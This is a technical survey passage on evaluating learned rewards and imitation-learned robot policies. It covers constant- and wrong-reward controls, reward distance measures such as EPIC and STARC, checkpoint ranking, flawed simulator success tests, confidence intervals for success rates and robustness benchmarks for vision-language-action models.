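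Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, with a reward for every recorded step, and doesn't let the policy try anything in the environment. This makes controls easy, because researchers can relabel the same recordings with a different reward and train again. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, did this with 17 sets of recordings from D4RL. They trained policies on the benchmark reward, on a reward of zero everywhere, and on the average reward of the recordings everywhere. These are some of the benchmark returns, averaged over three training runs. ("Medium" recordings come from a half-trained policy.)

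| Recordings | Benchmark reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0.0% |
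| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |

The last column measures how much performance depends on the benchmark reward:

degradation = max(G − best, 0) / (G − worst)

G is the return after training on the benchmark reward, and "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest of the three returns that don't use it. For the small maze, this gives

(104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5) = 47.9 / 54.9 = 87.3%

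and for HalfCheetah with medium recordings

(4,096.0 − 3,984.4) / (4,096.0 + 285.8) = 111.6 / 4,381.8 = 2.5%

The maze recordings show a ball rolling between random places, so nothing in them favours the target, and the policy needs a reward to learn where to stop. The HalfCheetah recordings come from a policy that already runs forward, so copying it is enough for the task. The training algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, makes such copying easy because it imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to better returns than expected. If every reward is zero, no action does better than expected, so all the weights are equal. Shin and colleagues show that the algorithm then becomes behavioural cloning.

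Degradation was below 5% for ten of the 17 sets. Shin and colleagues used a threshold of 20% to pick five that seemed suitable for testing learned rewards. They concluded that a trivial reward often leads to expert performance when all the recordings come from an expert. Their table doesn't support this very well. On HalfCheetah, the learner earned only 468 with expert recordings and the benchmark reward, about a ninth of what it earned with medium recordings, so training apparently failed whatever the reward was. A degradation of 0% can therefore mean either that the task doesn't need a reward or that training failed.

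The constant-reward control also makes some of their learned rewards look less impressive. They fitted rewards to comparisons of recorded clips and rescaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and training on the benchmark reward scores 100. On HalfCheetah with medium recordings, their best method scored 103, but by the figures in the table a constant reward scores 97. On the small maze, the same method scored 93.5 and a constant reward scores only 13, which is much better evidence that the reward network learned where the target was.

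Shin and colleagues also built tasks that copying can't solve. In one, the ball learned from people's comparisons to orbit an open maze counter-clockwise, although the recordings contained no complete orbit. In another, the learner had to spin a pole counter-clockwise on a moving cart. The pole spun that way on 72 of every 200 steps in the random recordings, and on 190 under the trained policy.

### Why wrong rewards can work

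Copying can't be the whole explanation, because offline learners with wrong rewards sometimes do better than the policies they learn from. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the benchmark reward. On Hopper, agents with these rewards often outperformed both behavioural cloning and the policy that produced the recordings. Some outperformed agents trained on the benchmark reward.

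Part of the reason is that offline algorithms are pessimistic. They have no data on what happens outside the recordings, so they treat it as bad. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The worst possible return is then −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100. Under a negated reward, a Hopper that keeps hopping might get −0.5 per step, for a return of −50. A fully pessimistic algorithm assigns −100 to any behaviour the recordings don't cover, so the policy keeps hopping.

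This works only if a fall counts as leaving the recordings. If it counted as an ordinary ending, followed by a return of zero, falling immediately would be better than getting a return of −50. When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards, they removed the final steps of falls from the Hopper and Walker2d recordings, so their control changed the data slightly as well as the reward.

The other part of the reason is that the recordings tend to favour good behaviour. A Hopper recording ends when the robot falls, so most long recordings show good behaviour, and a policy can stay within the recordings for long only by behaving the same way. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings stopped early when the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. The offline learner solved the task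 with each of the three wrong rewards, but cloning failed because it copied the bad recordings too. Recordings from an optimal policy have the strongest bias, since a learner can stay within them only by acting like that policy.

The effect weakened or disappeared where the recordings lacked this bias. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better there than cloning. On recordings that mixed medium and expert behaviour, they got worse as the reward became more wrong. On Hopper and Walker2d recordings from many stages of training, which contain several ways to stay upright, agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents with the benchmark reward. The effect also depended on the algorithm, and one called CQL failed almost completely on Walker2d with wrong rewards.

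Success rates have the same problem. On 15 Meta-World robot manipulation tasks, the two most pessimistic algorithms, trained with wrong rewards, generally matched or exceeded cloning's success rate, even with goals that the recordings didn't contain. In this data, successful recordings end with a marker that makes them count as lasting forever, while failures stop after 500 steps. A pessimistic learner therefore has a reason to succeed whatever the reward is.

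Li and colleagues suggest running wrong-reward controls routinely and summarising them in one number:

estimated bias = J* / (J* − J_worst)

J* is the best achievable return, and J_worst is the lowest return among the controls, which are trained on zero, random and negated rewards. If the best return is 100, the estimated bias is 5 when the worst control gets 80 and 1.25 when it gets 20. For the expert recordings of Hopper and Walker2d, the estimated bias was infinite because even the worst control did as well as the best policy.

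### The limits of a control

When a constant reward does as well as a learned one, the score doesn't support the learned reward, which may still be right. On HalfCheetah with medium recordings, even the benchmark reward hardly beats a constant, so scores there can't show that any reward is good.

If the constant reward does much worse, the learned reward must have supplied useful information or otherwise helped training. But this doesn't show that it captures the task. Tien and colleagues' feeding reward led to success in 60% of rollouts, which a constant reward probably wouldn't match, but it kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth. The control also has to use the same algorithm, termination rule and amount of tuning, or a difference in one of those may explain the gap. To find out what a learned reward would favour in other situations, researchers have to examine the function itself.

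### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Even when the benchmark reward is available, the size of the difference between it and the learned reward doesn't show whether the two rank policies in the same order, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC*. For example, R and 100 × R are far apart numerically but rank all policies in the same order, while 0.001 × R and −0.001 × R are very close but rank them in opposite orders.

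Another harmless change is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to every reward, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. A robot could get a bonus for moving the mug closer to the rack, for instance, and pay it back for moving the mug away. Over a rollout, the additions cancel except for −Φ(first state) and a final term that discounting shrinks to nothing in an endless episode. Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The only other change that preserves the ranking of all policies in a given environment is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average.

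Demonstrations leave much more open than this, because they show only what the expert chose. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns a reward that ranks A first and C above B. The agent still goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any demonstrations, since every policy is optimal under it.

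Demonstrations contain even less information about states that the expert never visits. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, fill this gap with an assumption. They clone the expert and then define the reward from the cloned policy:

reward = α × log(probability of the action under the cloned policy / probability under a neutral policy)

Suppose there are four actions, the neutral policy gives each a probability of 0.25, and the cloned policy gives the demonstrated one 0.9. With α = 1, the demonstrated action gets a reward of 1.28 and each of the others gets −2.01. In unfamiliar states, the cloned policy should fall back to the neutral one, so every action there gets a reward of zero. This is a sensible default that encourages the policy to return to the demonstrations. But the same construction gives almost any cloned policy, good or bad, a reward for which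 it is optimal, so being optimal for its learned reward is no evidence that a policy does the task.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that ignores shaping and scale, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It takes three steps.

1. Remove any shaping. From each reward R, compute a canonical version

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

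where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, with S and S′ drawn independently.

2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions. This removes differences of scale.

3. Convert the correlation to a distance, √((1 − ρ) / 2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

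In a tiny version of the mug task, the mug is either out of the rack or in it, so there are four possible moves. The first reward is 1 whenever the mug is in the rack after a move. The second is the same reward with shaping, where Φ is 2 in the rack and 0 outside it. The third rewards only putting the mug in. The table shows each reward and, after the arrow, its canonical version, calculated with γ = 0.9 and with both states and all four moves equally likely.

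| Move | Pays for being in the rack | Same, with shaping | Pays for arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out to out | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → −0.275 |
| Out to in | 1 → 0.5 | 2.8 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.275 |
| In to out | 0 → −0.5 | −2.0 → −0.5 | 0 → 0.225 |
| In to in | 1 → 0.5 | 0.8 → 0.5 | 0 → −0.225 |

The first two rewards look different but have identical canonical versions, so their distance is 0. The third looks similar to the first, and their raw numbers have a correlation of 0.58. After step 1 the correlation falls to 0.10, which gives a distance of 0.67. The distance should be large because a robot trained on the third reward would keep taking the mug out in order to put it back.

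Gleave and colleagues also tested the common practice of plotting learned return against benchmark return over a set of rollouts. When rollouts begin in different states, shaping can give the two returns almost any correlation. On a simple task where a robot accelerates along a line, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC's estimate was below 0.001.

### A small error on the wrong data

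The distance depends on the transitions used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues show how much this choice matters, using a maze where a ball has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They measured how far several rewards were from the benchmark reward on rollouts from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward.

| Reward | Distance on random rollouts | On expert rollouts | On the mixture | Benchmark return of new policy |
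|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, from states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, from states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance separated good from bad on each of the three sets and predicted which would work after the researchers moved the wall. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so anyone who judged the rewards by those policies would have approved of them. But new policies trained on the finished rewards failed.

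Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the benchmark reward except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. The expert almost never goes there, so on expert rollouts Mirage is estimated to be as close to the benchmark reward as the benchmark reward is to itself. A policy trained on Mirage goes to the wrong place. The mixture exposes the problem because it gets around the wall as the expert does but also moves randomly enough to stray from the goal.

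They also prove a limit on how much return someone can lose by training on the wrong reward:

loss ≤ 16 × K × size of the reward × distance / (1 − γ)

K is the largest factor by which the best policy for either reward makes a transition more often than it occurs in the data. With K = 10, rewards of typical size 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 16,000 times the distance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 200, so the formula is informative only for distances below 0.0125. The learned rewards that worked in the maze had distances of 0.026 to 0.1, so the formula would not have guaranteed their success under these assumptions. If the data leave out a transition that one of the best policies makes, no value of K is large enough and the formula guarantees nothing. Mirage comes close to this case, as do the low-error rewards that Fluri and colleagues constructed.

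### Later distances

Step 1 of EPIC draws the two states independently, so it evaluates the reward on moves that can't happen, such as a mug jumping across the kitchen in one step. A reward network has never trained on such moves, so its outputs for them are more or less arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes DARD, which draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves. This keeps the comparison closer to the reward's training data, but it only works if such a model is available. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the separate problem of samples that contain only a small share of the possible transitions.

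Skalse and colleagues object to both EPIC and DARD. DARD came without any limit on the possible loss, and the limit for EPIC covers only policies that are optimal for one of the two rewards. Real training usually stops short of the optimum. Their own family of distances, STARC, standardises each reward using the environment's dynamics, divides it by its size and measures the remaining difference. One way to do the first step is to pick any policy and compute

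average reward of the action − value of the current state + γ × average value of the next state

where a state's value is the return that the chosen policy would get from there. In the mug example, take the policy that never moves the mug. For the first two rewards, the four moves become 0, 10, −10 and 0. For the third they become 0, 1, 0 and 0. After division by size, the straight-line distance between the first and third is 0.77, on a scale that runs to 2.

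A small STARC distance guarantees that the worst-case loss is small, and a large distance guarantees that it is large. EPIC guarantees neither under Skalse and colleagues' definition of the loss. However, STARC's guarantee holds for only one environment. EPIC doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, so it can detect differences between rewards that would matter if the dynamics changed. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grids, two rewards have the same best policy when every move goes as planned, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the floor is slippery, one of the rewards makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile.

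All these distances need a second reward for comparison. In a benchmark, the second reward is the coded one, so a distance of zero shows only that the learner recovered the formula, including any bonus for standing still. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark creators could instead fit a reference reward to a large set of human data. Outside benchmarks, they suggest comparing several learned rewards and putting more trust in larger groups that agree. This is risky if all the rewards come from similar data, because they may well agree on the wrong answer for a situation that no recording shows, such as a spoon behind the head.

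### Choosing a policy without a benchmark reward

Someone training an imitator for a real task usually has to choose among dozens of candidate policies from different settings and points in training. Hussenot and colleagues simulated this choice. For each algorithm and task, they trained 500 agents, then repeatedly drew 25 settings at random, picked the best policy by some measure other than benchmark return, and then checked its benchmark return.

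The measure that worked best was the Wasserstein distance between the states the learner visits and those the expert visits. This is the average distance one would have to move the learner's states to turn them into the expert's. Using it to choose both the algorithm and its settings gave an average return similar to the demonstrator's on both the walking tasks and the hand tasks. Comparing against held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones made little difference, so holding demonstrations back may not be worth it.

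A close match between states doesn't prove that the task is finished. Hussenot and colleagues rescaled each coordinate to have a standard deviation of 1. If the mug's height has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, a mug hovering 2 centimetres above its slot is off by only 0.1 on that coordinate after rescaling. A policy that puts the mug in the rack by a different route could easily match the states less closely.

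The learned return did badly in adversarial imitation, probably because the reward keeps changing during training, and its scale depends on the settings. Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, found a simple correction:

relative return = learner's learned return / expert's learned return

The relative return is the learner's return divided by the expert's, with both computed using the current reward. Suppose the learner gets 40 and the expert 50 early in training, and both get 30 later. The learner's raw return has fallen, but its relative return has risen from 0.8 to 1.0. On Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, Chiang and colleagues saw the raw learned return rise and then fall in a way that didn't match the benchmark return. The relative return followed the benchmark return much better on all five of their MuJoCo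 tasks. Their method rewards moving towards states from which the expert's states are one step away, so its reward may be better suited to this comparison than an ordinary discriminator's output.

### Ranking robot checkpoints without running them

Both of these measures require rollouts, which are slow and sometimes dangerous on a real robot, so researchers who clone robot policies often use validation loss instead. They save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they compute the policy's actions in states from demonstrations it hasn't trained on and measure how far these actions are from the demonstrator's.

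Recent work has found validation loss a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robotic chess, the validation loss with 100 simulated demonstrations was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, when the success rate was still zero. The loss then more than doubled while the success rate rose to 10%.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares four types of policy over 930 rollouts on a low-cost arm. It concludes that validation loss is a good measure of learning but a poor one of performance on the robot. Much of the mismatch comes from policies that never start the task. Among the rollouts that did start, prediction error and success agreed well. The paper therefore recommends reporting success among started rollouts alongside overall success, which helps show what needs fixing.

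*Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports a similar mismatch on a tool-hanging task. Some policies refine each action over several rounds, and more rounds improved success without reducing the validation loss. The paper proposes a different measure, which takes the expert's actions in the recorded states most similar to the current one and counts only the part of the policy's action that no combination of them could produce. If those expert actions move the gripper left and right along a shelf, the measure ignores sideways differences but counts downward ones.

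Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, argue that such measures still treat every moment equally. A small error may be easy to correct, while a large one can ruin everything that follows. Their method works in four steps:

1. For each moment in a successful recording, find similar moments and measure how much the recorded actions differ. This sets a threshold, which is tight where the actions agree, as in careful placement, and loose where they vary.
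2. Divide the policy's error by the threshold. If the ratio x is at most 1, the score for that moment is 1. Otherwise it is exp(−(x − 1)).
3. Multiply the scores together from the start, so that a large error lowers every later value.
4. Average these running products over the recording, and then over all recordings.

The full method scores movement and rotation separately and combines them in a way that gives the lower score more weight. With a single score per moment, three invented policies on a five-step recording come out like this:

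| Policy | Error divided by threshold | Average error | RACE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, large error at step 2 | 0.2, 3.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| B, small errors throughout | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| C, large error at step 5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

A and C score better on average error, while B scores better on RACE. Kim and colleagues tested this idea by adding noise to a policy that had to put a lid on a box. Slight noise throughout the task lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points, and stronger noise only while the robot aligned the lid lowered it by 40 points. The average squared error changed by about 2.5% in both cases, but the RACE score changed by 1.4% with the slight noise and 53% with the stronger noise.

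In simulation, they ranked 12 checkpoints per training run on eight two-armed tasks and compared the rankings with success rates from 200 rollouts per checkpoint. With held-out demonstrations, the rank correlation was 0.83 for RACE and 0.52 for validation loss, though the figure for validation loss is very uncertain. The best checkpoint was among RACE's top three in 75% of runs, compared with 59% for validation loss. When they replaced the demonstrations with successful robot rollouts with added noise, the correlation was 0.78 for RACE and −0.47 for validation loss. They also ran 1,800 rollouts on a real arm with two kinds of policy. RACE ranked the checkpoints well for both, while validation loss nearly reversed the true order for one of them.

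These are strong results, but RACE can penalize a late error much less than an equally large early one, which is a weakness for detecting unfinished tasks. Policy C makes its large error at the last step, where a robot might let go of the mug too early, and still scores 0.83. An equally large error at step 2 lowers the score to 0.31, even if the robot could have recovered from it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that variation between successful recordings can't establish whether a policy would recover.

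The results also depend on the settings. The average rank correlation in simulation was 0.80 with settings chosen for each task and 0.69 with one shared set. Choosing settings by checking which ones predict success requires the rollouts that the method is meant to avoid. RACE also gives only a ranking, so the top-ranked of 12 checkpoints might succeed nine times in ten or hardly ever. Kim and colleagues recommend running the leading candidates on the robot before using one.

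## Success rates and automatic judges

Researchers usually choose between robot policies by comparing their success rates. In a simulator, a short piece of code called the success test checks whether each rollout succeeded. A rollout that ends with the mug hovering gets no partial credit. But someone has to write the test, and it can differ from the intended task just as a reward formula can.

### From returns to success rates

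In PickCube, one of ManiSkill's simulated manipulation tasks, a robot has to grasp a cube and move it to a target position. ManiSkill's source code for *pick_cube* counts a state as a success if the cube is within 2.5 centimetres of the target and the robot's joints are almost still. The code also checks whether the gripper is holding the cube, but success doesn't depend on this, which makes sense because the target may be in mid-air. In StackCube, the robot has to put one cube on top of another. According to Hao Su Lab's *Environments*, this counts as a success only if the stack is stable and the gripper has let go.

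PickCube also has a dense reward. Until the cube reaches the target, the reward at each step is

reward = c(gripper to cube) + 1 if holding the cube + c(cube to target) if holding the cube

where c = 1 − tanh(5 × distance in metres), which is 1 at zero distance and falls towards 0. A success earns 5. A robot that holds the cube 3 centimetres from the target gets 1 + 1 + 0.85 = 2.85 at every step, or 57% of the maximum, but its success rate is zero.

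Partial credit like this is one reason to report success rates. Another is that returns are hard to compare across tasks. Meta-World, a benchmark with up to 50 tasks, averages the success rate over all tasks and episodes. An average of returns would give the most weight to the tasks whose reward formulas produce the largest numbers. Success rates also work for cloned policies and real robots, which often have no reward formula. According to ManiSkill's *Setup*, a page on evaluation, success at any point in the episode is generally the only metric that matters for learning from demonstrations.

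A success rate of zero doesn't show whether the robot nearly finished or never moved, so some researchers split the test into stages. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) reports how often the robot lifts the object, and then how often it also brings the object to the right pose and lets go.

### Once or at the end

Meta-World passes a rollout if the test is true at any moment. For moving an object to a goal, *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) writes this as

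‖object position − goal position‖ < ε at least once

with ε as the threshold. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) is stricter. Its robot has to bring a cube within 2 centimetres and 22 degrees of a goal pose, and the rollout passes only if this is true at the end, because reaching a pose briefly is much easier than holding it.

If a robot puts the mug in the rack and then knocks it out, it passes a test that counts success at any point in the episode but fails one that checks only at the end. This seems to favour testing at the end, but such a test may also fail a cloned policy for moving needlessly after a good placement, because demonstrations often stop when the task is done and give the policy little to go on afterwards. Many benchmarks avoid the choice by stopping the episode at the first success, so they don't show whether the success would have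 lasted.

### A false pass and a false failure

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, looked for tests that give wrong results. In one example, a robot has to place an object, such as a computer mouse, on a stand. The test passes any state in which the object is within 3 centimetres of the stand horizontally and both grippers have received the command to open. It doesn't check the object's height or whether the object touches the stand.

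Song and colleagues had a simulated robot carry the mouse over the stand, lift it and send the command to open the gripper. The success test became true on the next physics step, before the fingers had moved, and the episode ended with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 centimetres above the stand. The opposite error is also possible. If the stand were wide and the robot set the mouse down firmly 3.5 centimetres from the centre, the test would count a successful placement as a failure.

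| Final state | Horizontal distance | Open command | Test | Person looking at the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse resting on the stand | 1 cm | Sent | Pass | Pass |
| Mouse held 21 cm above the stand | Under 3 cm | Sent | Pass | Fail |
| Mouse resting off-centre on the stand | 3.5 cm | Sent | Fail | Pass |

A tighter threshold would make the false failure more common without removing the false pass. A better fix is to measure whether the fingers still press on the mouse.

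### Errors in published tests

Song and colleagues automated the search. A language model reads the instruction and the test's code and suggests up to four situations per task that the test might get wrong. It then builds each one in the simulator and runs the original test. A second model, which is not given the code, judges from pictures of the scene whether the robot has followed the instruction. The method found 61 distinct errors in 49 tasks, from 568 suggestions for 142 tasks in three benchmarks. Two people checked the errors and confirmed every one.

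| Benchmark | False passes | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 |

Coded tests can be too generous or too strict. RoboCasa365 tends to leave out conditions. For example, it counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup. RoboDojo tends to add conditions that the instruction doesn't mention.

To measure the effect on real policies, Song and colleagues repaired the tests, required success to last for one second, and scored the same rollouts with the old and new tests. On RoboTwin, the success rate of π0.5, a widely used robot policy, fell from 46.2% to 42.3%, and about one in ten of its original successes were false. On RoboDojo, the success rate of a policy called VPP rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. The policies' ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

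Results on single tasks can be much worse than these averages suggest. On a task where the robot has to click a bell, π0.5 lost all its successes because its gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. Another policy, X-VLA, fell from 95% to 20%, while a third kept all its successes. Anyone who used the original scores to pick a policy for pressing buttons could have chosen very badly.

Other errors are simpler. *Faster and Better?* (2026) lists 22 benchmark bugs, including one in the RoboCasa task ArrangeDrinkware. The objects start and finish on the same counter, so the task counts as complete before the robot moves.

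Demonstrations can also show a requirement for success that the instruction omits. *OpenRUA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate robots without task-specific training, replayed demonstrations of opening a drawer and found that the drawer typically ended at 156 of its 160 millimetres of travel. An imitator can learn to open it that far, whereas an agent given only the written instruction might reasonably stop sooner and fail.

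### Eighteen out of twenty

Even a perfect test leaves uncertainty when there are few rollouts. Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. The usual textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval behaves better with small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, this is

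(0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192 = 0.70 to 0.97

The robot's long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would give a lower limit of only 84%. Many more trials would narrow the interval. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 381 of 400 simulated episodes, which gives an interval of 93% to 97%.

Comparing two policies is harder still. Even if one succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and another in 14 of 20, the difference could be due to chance. If the two were equally good, their eight failures would be split at least this unevenly about 24% of the time. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials, which is too few to separate them with confidence.

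The interval also assumes that future trials resemble the past ones and that the verdicts are right. It does not account for false passes, or for how the success rate might differ in a new kitchen or with a second policy trained the same way.

### Coded tests against human judgement

In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) had both people and coded tests score the same simulated rollouts. In their benchmark, a robot gets a video of a person doing a task and has to do the same task in its own scene. The benchmark has four levels: at L0 the scene matches the video, at L1 the objects have moved, at L2 the robot gets a different object of the same kind, and at L3 it gets a different kind of object that serves the same purpose, such as a tap instead of a teapot.

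The coded test passes a rollout if all the goal conditions hold at the end. Human evaluators watched the video and the rollouts, marked each rollout as a success, a partial success or a failure, and gave it a quality score from 0 to 10. The human success rate, which counted only full successes, had a correlation of 0.858 with the coded success rate. The share of subgoals completed, split by level, had a correlation of 0.861 with the quality score.

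Zhou, Cai and colleagues plot the agreement at each level as curves instead of reporting separate correlations. On tasks from the training set, the average coded success rate was 0.62 at L0, 0.57 at L1, 0.48 at L2 and 0.63 at L3. The human scores also dipped at L2 and recovered at L3.

They conclude that the coded test is a faithful, low-effort substitute for human judgement in simulation. This is fair for comparing policies, but the correlations are between success rates, so they don't show whether the test and people agree on single rollouts. If the test's success rate were 20 percentage points higher than people's in every case, the correlation would still be 1. And if the test passed five of ten rollouts and people passed the other five, both success rates would be 50% even though they disagreed on every rollout.

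The agreement also doesn't hold for real robots. Their human-judged success on training tasks stayed at about 0.54 from L0 to L2 and fell to 0.39 at L3, where the simulated score was highest. Zhou, Cai and colleagues think this is because robots could often handle the limited set of simulated L3 objects with familiar movements.

Their most useful check for imitation was to show the robot a video of a different task, leave its scene unchanged, and test whether it still did the original task.

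| Policy | Success with the right video | With a video of a similar task |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| XSkill | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.67 | 0.03 |

All four policies clearly used the demonstration. But ACT still succeeded in 30% of rollouts when given a video of an unrelated task, presumably because it had seen the scene in training and had learned what usually happens there. The coded test can't distinguish such a success from imitation. Swapping the video serves as a control for success rates, roughly like a wrong-reward control for learned rewards.

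### What a pass leaves out

A pass is also weak evidence of how the robot did the task. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that an agent can earn the same reward as its teacher while behaving completely differently. Two rollouts that pass the same test can differ just as much. Monteiro and colleagues also describe the reverse case, a learner that follows its teacher's path through a maze almost exactly but stops before the exit.

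A success threshold can hide large errors. *The Imitator Game* counts a pouring attempt as successful if at least 20 units of liquid end up in the cup and at most 20 are spilled, so a robot that pours 20 units into the cup and 20 onto the table passes.

Success tests can also miss safety problems. *OpenRUA* describes contact forces strong enough to shift the robot's base and lift its torso by up to 0.34 metres. A test that checks only the final positions of objects won't detect such a collision. Researchers can add a force limit to the test, but only if they anticipate the problem.

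The survey *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) lists some measures that add detail, such as completion time and success weighted by path length. Weighting by path length usually means that a success counts as half if its route is twice as long as the shortest one. This rewards efficiency, which isn't always the demonstrator's goal, since a person carrying a full cup may deliberately take a longer route.

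### Near-perfect scores in a familiar scene

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually learn from demonstrations, and LIBERO is a standard benchmark for them. Its test tasks differ from its training tasks only by small changes in where the objects start.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings in LIBERO tasks. Policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to around zero on some of these changes. Two of them, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely once an object was moved by more than 0.2 simulator units, because they reached for its old position. In one test, the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the robot still closed its gripper where it had been. When they replaced the instruction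 with random letters, the robot still picked up the dressing.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven things one at a time. These are some of their success rates, in per cent:

| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose | Objects added or moved | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 78.5 |
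| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 80.0 |

The drops for object layout are mostly smaller than in *LIBERO-PRO*, partly because this category includes adding irrelevant objects, which lowered success rates only slightly for several of the policies. Moving the target lowered them much more. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, policies still tended to fetch the soup.

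In most of the original passes, the soup really was in the basket, but this doesn't show that the robot can find soup. The 97% success rate may still be the right number for a factory where the camera and positions are fixed.

Newer policies do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports one that scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on the 10,030 variants in *LIBERO-Plus*, without extra training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8% on the variants. It scores 96.2% when the robot starts in another pose, but 60.9% when the camera moves and 58.4% when the layout changes.

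*RageVLA* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the data, because LIBERO's 50 demonstrations of each task use almost the same layout. It proposes training with every object in a random position and with reworded instructions. It also gives the policy accurate object positions as an input. This policy's performance falls far more slowly than π0.5's as objects move further from their usual places.

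Changed scenes can contain bad tests too. In *OpenRUA*, 17 of 104 failures on *LIBERO-PRO* came from two tasks where the test named a different object from the instruction or a region too small for the object. Other failures involved a bowl 106 millimetres wide and a gripper that opens to at most 80 millimetres. The robot can still manage the bowl from some starting positions, but a low score with this bowl is partly due to the gripper's size.

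### Vision-language models as judges

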